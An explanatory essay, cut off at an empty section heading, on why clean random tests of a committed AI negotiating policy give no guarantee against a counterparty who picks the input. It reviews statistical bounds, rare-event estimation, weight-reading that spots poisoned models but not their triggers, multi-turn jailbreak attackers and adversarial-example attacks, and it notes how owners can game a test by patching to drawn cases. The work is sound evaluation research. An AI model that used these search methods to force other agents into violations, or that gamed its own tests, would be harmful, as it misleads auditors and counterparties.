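# Why random tests of a committed AI policy give no guarantee when a counterparty chooses the situation

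## Commitments, policies and the tests meant to vouch for them

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction that someone places on their own later choices so that other people will choose differently now. People commit themselves with contracts, deposits, public statements and standing instructions to an agent. They can also use software. A program that negotiates prices for its owner can follow a fixed rule that nobody will revise during the talks, and the owner can try to convince the other side of this by handing over the program and inviting them to test it. When the program is a neural network, the natural test is a large batch of randomly drawn cases. A clean result puts an upper limit on how often the program breaks its rule in cases of that sort. But the program may face different cases in the negotiation, because the other side usually has some say over its inputs.

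### Why a commitment needs an audience

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, distinguishes making a commitment from making it credible. An actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or would leave it worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. Either can exist without the other. A binding letter of instruction convinces nobody if it stays locked in a drawer, while a good bluffer can be believed without being bound to anything.

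The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves nothing, since the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000, he forfeits $5,000. Any price above $16,000 now costs him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he will walk away. The seller does best to accept $16,000. This works only if the seller knows about the bet. Otherwise, the buyer has just given up his freedom to pay, say, $17,000 for a house he values at $20,000.

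In an everyday example from the same essay, a driver threatens to bump any car that does not give way. Doing so would dent his own car too, so he doesn't want to do it, either before or after the other driver decides. He never has to if the other driver believes him, but otherwise he can either back down or bump the car and pay for the repairs.

A lender pays out money today and relies on the borrower's promise to repay it later, when keeping it would suit the borrower better. Schelling argued that an agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. He therefore counted a corporation's "right" to be sued as a real privilege, because the company could hardly borrow without it.

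The driver and the borrower have both committed to doing something they would rather not do when the moment comes. Their audience knows this and looks for ways out. Schelling warned that a threat is weaker if the threatened side can see any loophole in it, and he recommended leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out.

Software looks attractive as a commitment device because a program with a fixed rule resembles one of Schelling's examples, a buying agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent can't offer more, and the seller can see that he can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists AI agents among possible commitment devices, but warns that the ability to commit would also help an extortionist.

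Schelling noted that people can prove a claim about their health by calling on a reputable doctor, and a claim about their costs by opening their audited books. The owner of an AI agent can try both kinds of proof. Disclosing the program is like opening the books, and letting others run it is like a medical examination.

### What a policy is, and why reading it is not enough

OpenAI's *Part 1*, from a course on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), defines a policy as the rule by which an agent decides what to do. The rule may return a single action for each input, or a set of probabilities from which the agent draws its action. In a neural-network policy, the rule is a long series of calculations that combine the input, expressed as numbers, with other numbers called weights to determine the action. Training adjusts the weights until the actions score well. Nobody writes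 the rule down. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

An ordinary program's behavior can sometimes be predicted by reading its code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) starts with an agent called CooperateBot, whose two lines of code take in the other agent's source code, ignore it and return "cooperate". Anyone who reads those lines knows what CooperateBot will do against every opponent. Prediction quickly gets harder, even when the code is readable. When Critch and colleagues moved on to agents that search for proofs about each other, part of the study of program equilibrium in game theory, they found counterintuitive outcomes even though they could see every line of code.

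Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call neural policies opaque to other agents and propose that agents exchange source code instead. They also point out that no algorithm can verify the behaviour of every possible program. That theorem doesn't rule out verifying a network of fixed size with inputs of limited length, since one could in principle run the network on every input and record what it does. In practice there are too many inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about $10^{4699}$ different messages of 1,000 pieces.

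Until recently, it was reasonable to say that nobody could read a rule off a network's weights. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could look at the raw weights of small networks and name what each had learned to do. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and got the same result. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game for four game-playing networks in every run, and their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters shuffled the weights. But on three new games the team had designed, Astra worked out where things are on the board and mostly missed how the game works.

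The best case for reading a policy's weights comes from Crayton (2026), *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*. Crayton gave a mid-size open language model the weights of policies for simple repeated games, 1,218 numbers per policy, and asked for the rule each policy followed. The model recovered it in 62 of 66 replies, including all 18 in which the policy came from ordinary training. If bargaining agents were that small, disclosing their weights might nearly suffice. But these policies receive only the opponent's last move (one of two) and a flag for the first round. There are just 1,024 possible ten-round histories of the opponent's moves, so Crayton could check an answer against all of them. That exhaustive check isn't possible for an agent that reads messages.

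For a commitment, the exceptions matter more than the general rule, and weight reading has done worst on exceptions. When Crayton altered one output of a policy that played optimally, the model located the fault in 5 of 18 replies. Part of the difficulty was probably working out what correct play would have been, which a stated commitment would supply. In a more direct test, Goworek and colleagues showed Astra the weights of small language models, some of which behaved maliciously when a hidden trigger appeared. Astra picked out a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs and one poisoned afterwards in 7 of 10, but it never found the trigger or described the behaviour. An auditor with these results would know that something was wrong with the policy but not when it would misbehave.

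Someone reading a network's weights can also see what they expect to see. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each. In one trial, Ahmed had changed the order of the classes. The model still found which outputs belonged together, but it gave them the usual class names in the usual order, and every name was wrong. Most of these results come from single runs, so they suggest a weakness without measuring it well. Still, someone who has just heard an agent's owner announce a rule would find it hard to read the weights without that rule in mind.

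Having a network's weights does not mean being able to compute with them. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model specially trained for the task could work out a one-layer toy network's outputs from its weights, but only when the calculation was broken into explicit steps. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) draws the same distinction for networks that make clinical predictions, and gives the model reading the weights a calculator.

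So people test the policy by running it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that even someone who can't see inside the black box can run the same code many times on different inputs. This is an advantage over testing a person, since nobody can put a driver at the same junction ten thousand times and wipe his memory after each approach. But the runs give only an estimate of how the policy behaves. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) notes that if someone set every weight by hand for a stated reason, others can check the whole network against a specification, whereas they estimate a trained network's quality on cases held out from training. Schelling had already described a similar makeshift in human bargaining, where the parties may agree to let specified samples of performance stand for the whole when nobody can observe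 whether a person keeps a promise in full.

### A refusal at 40 units

Suppose two parties have to divide 100 units. One proposes a split, and the other, an AI agent, accepts or refuses it. If the agent refuses, neither party gets anything. The agent's owner announces that the agent will refuse any share below 40, and publishes the weights of its policy. Assume that the agent will use the published weights, and that the policy always gives the same answer to the same input.

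The policy behaves nearly as the owner said it would. It refuses offers of 39, 25 or 1 units when they are worded plainly, and in most strange wordings too. But in a few odd situations it accepts a share of 1. An invented example is an offer written as a customs declaration after a long exchange about delivery dates. Nobody put these exceptions in, and the owner doesn't know about them.

A *situation* is everything the policy receives as input when it acts, including the share on offer, the wording of the offer and any earlier messages. Two offers of 1 unit in different words are different situations, and the policy may refuse one and accept the other. A *violation* is an action that breaks the commitment, here accepting any share below 40 units. Refusing 45 units is not a violation, because the commitment covers only offers below 40. The *failure set*, $F$, contains all the situations in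 which the policy violates its commitment. It depends on the policy's weights and the wording of the commitment, and testing the policy does not change it.

To test the policy at random, the tester needs a source of situations. The *test distribution*, $D$, assigns each situation the probability with which the tester will draw it. A tester might, for example, pick a share between 0 and 100 with equal chances and paste it into a message taken at random from a file of old negotiations. A *random test* uses situations drawn independently from $D$, so that no draw affects another and all follow the same probabilities (statisticians write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). The *violation rate*, $p$, is the probability that the policy violates its commitment in a situation drawn from $D$. For a policy that always answers the same input in the same way, this is simply the probability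 that $D$ gives to the failure set:

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in F].$$

If the policy chooses its actions by lot, $p$ also averages over that lottery.

The violation rate depends on both the policy and the test distribution. If situations in $F$ make up one draw in a million, $p$ is one in a million. A second tester whose file of old negotiations contains ten times as many customs declarations might face a rate of ten in a million with the same policy, without either tester having made a mistake. A situation that cannot be drawn from either file adds nothing to either rate, however the policy would behave in it.

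A *counterparty* is an agent that deals with the policy, has its own interests and can influence which situation arises. In the example, the counterparty makes the proposal, picking the number, writing the message and deciding what to talk about beforehand.

### Where situations come from

Once the agent is at work, its situations no longer come from the tester's file, and some arise by chance. For example, a warehouse system might send the agent offers whenever stock runs low, using a fixed template and a share set by the day's prices. This process doesn't depend on the agent's weak spots. If the tester built $D$ from the same system's records, the agent will break its commitment about as often at work as it did on $D$.

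Other situations come from a user who doesn't care how the agent answers, such as a clerk who types in offers for a firm and earns the same wage whatever the split. The clerk may abbreviate, switch languages or paste in half an email, and the tester's file may contain no messages like these. The failure rate in use can then be higher or lower than $p$. Machine-learning researchers call this distributional shift. It causes plenty of trouble, but the clerk isn't steering towards the failure set. The tester can collect a few months of the clerk's messages, rebuild $D$ from them and test again.

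Unlike a random test, a counterparty who gains from a violation has a reason to look for situations that produce one. If the agent accepts a share of 1, the proposer keeps 99 units, where the commitment would have left at most 60. Wanting a better price is motive enough, without any malice, and human bargainers have always looked for such situations. Schelling describes how a negotiator facing a union committed to a wage figure may bring in fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage, or argue that a word like "productivity" has several meanings, until the union can no longer tell whether it is keeping its commitment. The negotiator thus creates a situation that the union did not foresee when it made the commitment. The union can at least notice the manoeuvre and walk out, whereas a fixed policy gives whatever answer its weights produce in the situation that the counterparty has created.

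*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises the same worry about AI agents, which may do well among partners who share their objectives and still fail against hostile ones. Training a negotiating agent on counterparties whose tactics vary too little could leave it badly overconfident when the stakes are high, and other agents, or their designers, will have an incentive to keep adapting to whatever it does. The survey argues for this but does not measure it. The incentive to adapt explains why rebuilding $D$ works less well here than it did for the clerk. The clerk's habits don't depend on the policy, whereas a counterparty with a stake in the outcome chooses offers according to the policy's weaknesses and may change them as soon as the owner changes the policy.

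A random test on a well-chosen $D$ covers the situations that chance will produce. Does it also cover the situations chosen by a counterparty that gains from a violation?

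## What a clean random test proves

Take again the agent that should refuse any share below 40 units, and suppose that its violation rate on the test distribution $D$ is $p$. A situation drawn from $D$ produces no violation with probability $1-p$. If the tester draws $n$ situations independently, these probabilities multiply, and the whole test comes out clean with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A policy that breaks its commitment in 1 of every 100 randomly drawn situations has a 0.7% chance of passing all 500 tests. If it breaks the commitment in 1 of every 10,000, the chance is 95%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against high violation rates but almost no evidence against very low ones.

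To get an upper limit on $p$, find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly $-3$. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this shortcut in 1983 as the "rule of three", for medical studies in which no patient had suffered the harm being studied. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without a serious complication. In the published series they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. The shortcut is accurate even for small samples. At $n = 20$ it gives 15%, and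 the exact figure is 14%.

After 30,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million takes 100 times as many clean tests, or about 3 million. If the agent's true rate is 1 in a million, all 30,000 tests will come out clean 97% of the time, and the tester will almost certainly never see the offer written as a customs declaration.

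### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the testing procedure. A tester who follows the rule has at most a 5% chance of announcing a limit below the true violation rate, whatever that rate is.

A policy that passes the test does not necessarily have a 95% probability of being below the limit. If a workshop produces only policies with a violation rate of 2 in 10,000, about one in 400 of them will pass a test of 30,000 cases, and the announced limit of 1 in 10,000 will be wrong for every one that does. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee because it rarely passes such policies, but that doesn't protect a buyer who looks only at the ones that passed.

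Estimating how probable a low violation rate is after the test requires an estimate of how probable it was before. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including this prior information explicitly in the calculation. They warn that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations, and that a cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions when someone reuses it later. An insurer who treats an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 as the agent's actual rate would expect 100 violations in a million negotiations, whereas a true rate of one in a million would produce about one.

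### When some tests fail

Suppose that the agent breaks its commitment three times in the 30,000 tests. The rule of three no longer applies, but an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 does. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of tests with a violation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$, and with 30,000 tests the square root is about 0.0071. Three violations make $\hat p = 0.0001$, so the limit is 0.0072, or 72 in 10,000. This is much looser than the limit from the exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, which is about 2.6 in 10,000.

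Hoeffding's bound is loose here because the same margin has to cover policies that fail half the time, whose results vary far more from test to test. The margin also shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million clean tests. But the bound also covers graded scores, such as the fraction of the 100 units that the agent gives away, where the exact yes-or-no calculation doesn't apply.

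Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed reference refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate. The two-sided version of Hoeffding's bound would put the upper limit at 8.7%.

### What the limit takes for granted

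All these limits assume that the tester draws the situations independently, the policy is fixed before the draw, the scoring is correct, and the policy is later used on situations from the same $D$.

Test cases that share a source may not be independent. Suppose the tester makes the 30,000 offers by rewriting messages from 1,200 old negotiations, 25 offers to each. If the agent handles one offer from a negotiation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the later ones add less information. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With 25 cases per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 tests then provide as much information as about 8,800 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 3.4 in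 10,000. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends modeling the dependence itself for the final figure.

The owner must also fix the policy before anyone draws the test situations. An owner who sees them first could patch the agent to refuse in exactly those 30,000, and the agent would pass regardless of what it did in other situations. Even an honest owner can mislead, to a lesser degree, by trying repeatedly. A policy with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of a clean test. If the owner trains 20 such policies and tests each on fresh draws, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and can be published. The counterparty therefore needs to know how many policies the owner tested.

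Scoring is harder when the agent writes messages than in the example, where it either accepts a share below 40 or doesn't. The agent might answer "we could live with that", and somebody has to decide whether this is an acceptance. If the scorer catches only half of the violations, a clean test limits the rate of violations it would catch, and the limit on the true rate is twice as high. The scorer also has to count the right thing. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted prompts. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

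The premise about later use can fail even when nobody is trying to exploit the policy. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user messages. On two measures of textual similarity, the collections' prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another but about 0.06 against the users' messages. A clean result on either collection is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, although the gap doesn't measure how far the prompts are from those of real attackers. Rebuilding $D$ from real messages, as with the clerk, can narrow such a gap, but not once a counterparty picks the situation.

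### How far a clean result should move a belief

Even with every premise in place, a clean test may change a sensible person's mind very little. Kaur measures the change with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the violation rate is high divided by its probability if the rate is low. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. For a clean run of 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, with a high rate of 0.001 and a low rate of 0.0005, the ratio is

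$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the higher one a probability of 44%.

Kaur compares two rates only a factor of two apart because safety reports commonly claim improvements of about a half. That choice makes a clean result look weak, but widening the gap doesn't help much. Even when the higher rate is compared with a policy that never violates its commitment, the ratio is 0.59, and the higher rate still has a probability of 37%.

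The same formula gives the figures below. Each row assumes that, before the test, the policy is equally likely to have the listed violation rate or half that rate, and shows the probability of the higher rate after a clean test.

| Higher rate | After 520 clean tests | After 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 18% |
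| 1 in a million | 50% | 49.6% |

A clean test is therefore strong evidence against common failures, and Kaur uses this point to defend benchmarks from critics who think they are nearly worthless. When failures are rare, observing one gives the tester more information than observing none. In Kaur's example of 520 tests and possible failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54.

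Kaur also assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tests. Even if all of them come back clean, the result cannot halve the odds in favour of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. A small bargaining policy may need little enough compute to run a hundred million times, which would lower this limit a thousandfold but not remove it.

A tester who attacks the policy can learn more from each attempt. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack campaign breaks an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. A failed campaign then gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean random prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the attacker sends, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

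### Estimating rates below the limit

So far, each test has produced only a yes or a no. A tester can learn more from a situation by measuring how close the policy came to a violation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that choose their words partly at random. It defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 on average, the elicitation probability is 0.001, which a single refusal would not reveal. In the terms used here, the violation rate $p$ is the average elicitation probability over $D$. Small values add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63%.

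To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $e$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log e)$, which rises with $e$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries can measure the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and the line then predicts the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query among 100,000.

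To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries trying to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small batch of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the batch sizes they tried, 72% did. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than judging whole responses but is only a proxy for useful instructions.

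If an agent always gives the same answer to the same input, its elicitation probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a tester has nothing to extrapolate from. But if its network computes a probability of accepting and the agent accepts whenever this exceeds one half, a tester with the weights can extrapolate from that probability instead. Jones and colleagues tried something close to this with two-option questions about actions such as seeking power. They took test sets in which no system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) had raised the probability of the bad option above one half, and forecast how often a prompt would do so in a larger set. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about eleven, compared with a factor of more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

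This forecast is useful, but it depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data, whereas the rule of three gives a limit that holds whatever the failure set looks like. If the agent's chance of accepting a low offer rises gradually as the wording gets stranger, the ten highest scores will show it, but they may show nothing if the customs declaration triggers a failure and similar wordings don't cause even partial ones. Jones and colleagues caution that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

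Another approach moves towards the failures in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, first define a $D$ of their own, by feeding random numbers through a fixed map that turns them into prompts. They run the model on a batch of prompts and rank the responses by severity, for instance by length if the worry is a model that won't stop writing. They keep the prompts with the most severe responses and make small random changes to the numbers behind them, rejecting any change that drops the severity below the cut-off. Then they raise the cut-off and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the batch, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million:

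$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

It would take about a million random test runs to produce such an event once. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 runs, on 12 models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their estimates changed considerably with the prompt distribution, and they warn against treating them as rates in real use.

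A low estimate from such a method may also mean that the search failed. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared estimators on small models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that triggered the rarest events, so they returned an estimate of zero. A method that used the network's internal activity avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider the better error in an audit for catastrophic risks.

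Even when these methods estimate failure rates below 1 in 10,000, the estimates apply only to draws from a stated distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries have the same distribution as queries in deployment. In their misuse experiments, attackers send queries from a fixed source and don't adjust them to the model's replies. They leave adaptive attackers to later work. They also list a drawback of deliberately searching for failures, which is that the search can find some "too rare to ever come up in practice". But a counterparty who runs the same search can cause one of those failures by choosing the situation that triggers it.

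## How the counterparty's choice removes the guarantee

A random test estimates an average. Write $e(x)$ for the chance of a violation in situation $x$, the elicitation probability of Jones and colleagues. The violation rate is its average over $D$:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(x)].$$

A counterparty that picks the situation doesn't have to accept the average. Let $R$, the reachable set, contain every situation that it can bring about. It can present the one where the policy is most likely to fail, so its chance of getting a violation is

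$$\max_{x \in R} e(x).$$

A small average puts no useful limit on this maximum, because a situation that $D$ produces once in a million draws adds at most one in a million to $p$, even if the policy fails there every time.

### Two policies that the test cannot tell apart

Suppose there are two versions of the agent that should refuse any share below 40 units. The first refuses every such share. The second does the same except in one situation, $x^*$, where it accepts an offer of 1 unit written as a customs declaration. Suppose also that $D$ gives $x^*$ a probability of one in a million.

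At that rate, a test of 30,000 random draws misses $x^*$ 97% of the time. When it does, both policies give the same answers to all 30,000 offers, so no statistical method can distinguish the policies from those answers. But a counterparty that presents $x^*$ always gets a violation from the second policy and never from the first.

Suppose the tester still wants a 95% upper limit on the violation rate against this counterparty. The second policy's true rate is 1, so a valid procedure must return a limit of 1 in at least 95% of its tests. Only about 3% of tests include $x^*$, so in at least 92% of all tests the procedure returns 1 even though the record contains only correct refusals. The first policy produces the same record in those tests, so any procedure that is valid for both policies must also give this flawless policy a limit of 1, the worst possible, at least 92% of the time.

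A bigger test helps only if the tester knows how rare the failure is. Three million draws will probably catch $x^*$ if $D$ gives it a probability of one in a million, but they will miss it 99.7% of the time if the probability is one in a billion. When an agent reads messages of 1,000 word-pieces, there are so many possible messages that nearly all of them must have probabilities far below one in a billion.

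This is consistent with the rule of three. Its derivation gives each situation a probability of $1-p$ of passing without a violation, which is correct for a situation drawn from $D$. If the counterparty picks a situation $x$, the probability is $1-e(x)$, and the test has not measured $e(x)$.

### Trying again

Few counterparties control every word that a policy reads, and some can do no more than draw again. Suppose a counterparty draws situations from $D$, runs the published policy on each at home, and takes the first one that produces a violation to the negotiation. If the policy always answers the same input in the same way, the violation will happen again there. The chance of finding at least one in $k$ draws is

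$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, the counterparty has a 63% chance of finding a violation in 10,000 draws and a 95% chance in 30,000. The owner needed 30,000 clean tests to put the limit at 1 in 10,000. If the policy's true rate is at that limit, a counterparty that runs as many trials as the tester did will almost certainly find a violation. One that can run only 100 draws succeeds at most 1% of the time, so a clean test still protects the owner from counterparties that can run far fewer trials than the tester did.

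In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a crude attack of this kind on image classifiers, called the test set attack. The attacker feeds in ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. This works on any classifier with a test error above zero. They point out that many published defences against subtler attacks had raised the error rate on ordinary images, which made the test set attack easier.

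The counterparty can also draw situations from its own source, and then the violation rate on that source replaces $p$ in the formula. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on a handwritten-digit classifier whose makers had hardened it against small pixel changes. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, without using the network's weights or training data. The median number of attempts before the network made a mistake was six.

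If the policy chooses its actions partly by lot, a counterparty may be content with a situation in which the agent accepts half the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the matching formula for language models. The chance that the worst of $k$ drawn queries has a violation probability above a threshold $\tau$ is

$$1 - \Pr_{x \sim D}[e(x) \le \tau]^k.$$

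If 1 situation in 10,000 has an $e$ above one half, 10,000 draws will include at least one of them 63% of the time.

### Tilting the odds

Some counterparties can make a kind of situation more common without being able to dictate the exact one. For example, a supplier might send mostly cross-border orders, knowing that these are more likely to lead to customs paperwork, while the owner's own system still writes the message that the agent reads. Suppose the supplier can replace $D$ with any distribution $Q$ that makes no situation more than $W$ times as likely as before. This $W$ is the tilt factor. Then

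$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[e(x)] = \sum_x Q(x)\,e(x) \le W \sum_x D(x)\,e(x) = Wp,$$

and since no probability exceeds 1, the violation rate under $Q$ is at most $\min(1, Wp)$.

If the policy is deterministic, a counterparty that knows the failure set can reach this bound exactly. It multiplies the probability of every situation in $F$ by $W$ and scales the rest down so that the probabilities sum to 1. If $Wp$ is 1 or more, it instead draws only from $F$ and gets a violation every time. If the policy randomizes its actions, the counterparty does best by drawing only from the fraction $1/W$ of $D$ where $e$ is highest, and its success rate is the average of $e$ over that fraction. This average equals $Wp$ only if the policy never fails outside that fraction.

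Suppose 30,000 clean tests have put the limit on $p$ at 1 in 10,000. With a tilt factor of 100, the owner can still promise a violation rate of at most 1%, but with a tilt factor of 10,000 the bound rises to 1 and the owner can promise nothing. For a tilt factor of $W$, keeping the 1% promise takes about $300W$ clean tests, which is 3 million when $W$ is 10,000.

The same cap appears in a branch of algorithm theory called smoothed analysis. Its founding example is the simplex method for linear programming, which is fast in practice but takes exponential time on rare inputs constructed to be hard. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) lets an adversary choose any distribution whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times the uniform one, and the input is then drawn at random from that distribution. Here, $W = 1/\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$ the adversary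 has no choice, and as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero the model approaches the worst case. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states the cap relative to any base distribution, so $D$ can replace the uniform one.

Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects tilting with redrawing. One can generate a draw from the adversary's distribution alongside $k$ independent draws from the base distribution, in such a way that the adversary's draw is among the $k$ with probability at least

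$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{W}\right)^k.$$

For a tilt factor of 100 and 300 draws, this is 95%. Tilting the odds by a factor of 100 therefore helps the counterparty little more than choosing from 300 random situations would.

The counterparty can choose a new distribution in each negotiation after seeing what happened in earlier ones. The cap of $Wp$ applies to each negotiation, so the expected number of violations over $T$ negotiations is at most $TWp$, however the counterparty adapts. With 1,000 negotiations, a tilt factor $W$ of 100 and a violation rate $p$ of 1 in 10,000, that is at most 10.

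The tester can't learn $W$ by running the policy, because $W$ depends on what stands between the counterparty and the agent, such as a system that rewrites incoming messages or a clerk who decides which offers to forward. If the counterparty can send $x^*$ word for word, $W$ is at least $1/D(x^*)$, which is a million in the example.

### Free choice and constructed situations

If the counterparty can choose any situation in the reachable set, it can always cause a violation as long as the policy is certain to fail in at least one of those situations. The size of the failure set and $p$ no longer matter.

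The failing situation may have probability zero under $D$. For example, the tester's file may contain no customs declarations. The violation rate on $D$ can then be exactly zero. Even if the tester knows this for certain, a counterparty that writes a customs declaration still gets 99 of the 100 units every time.

Ian Goodfellow, who worked on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, gives an example from image recognition. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel of an image by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's error. These images have zero volume in the space of all images, so random sampling from that space would never produce one. But for most undefended classifiers, they very probably include an error. Goodfellow argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find and highly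 repeatable.

The size of the reachable set depends on what the counterparty has to preserve. Gilmer and colleagues compare someone who illegally streams a boxing match, and so has to start from that match and keep it watchable, with a spammer, who can write anything that still delivers the advertisement. The proposer in the bargaining example is like the spammer, since the message has to convey an offer of 1 unit but can otherwise vary freely.

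Much of the research on defending image classifiers assumed a weaker attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The usual robustness score is the share of random images on which this attacker fails. Gilmer and colleagues note that this score is also an average over the data distribution. It therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker who can choose the starting image would fail.

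### When only some counterparties choose

An agent may meet many counterparties, of which a share $h$ choose freely and the rest send whatever comes up. If free choice always produces a violation, the overall violation rate is

$$(1-h)\,p + h.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and one counterparty in 1,000 chooses freely, the total rate is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the rate the test was estimating. Once $h$ is much larger than $p$, improving the agent's behaviour on $D$ barely changes the total rate.

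If a counterparty who chooses freely succeeds only some of the time, the second term becomes $h$ times the success rate. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this product to estimate how often a language model breaks its safety rules across a whole population of users, treating ordinary users' contribution as negligible. Their attacker is a second language model that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request over up to 20 turns. It succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time, depending on the turn. If one user in 1,000 attacks this way, the overall rate is between 5 and 25 in 100,000. Wang and colleagues chose the share of attackers themselves and don't claim to have modelled how real users behave.

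The share of attackers matters to an owner deciding whether to harden a policy, because hardening can make the policy worse on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers under one type of attack. One hardened classifier beat the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the other was never the best choice. These figures apply only to that attack, and the share of attackers can change. When a violation is worth 99 units and an honest deal at most 60, other counterparties have a reason to learn how to cause the violation.

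The overall rate is the right figure for someone insuring all of the agent's deals, but not for judging whether a particular counterparty will believe the commitment, because that counterparty knows whether it can produce $x^*$.

### Spread and concentrated failures

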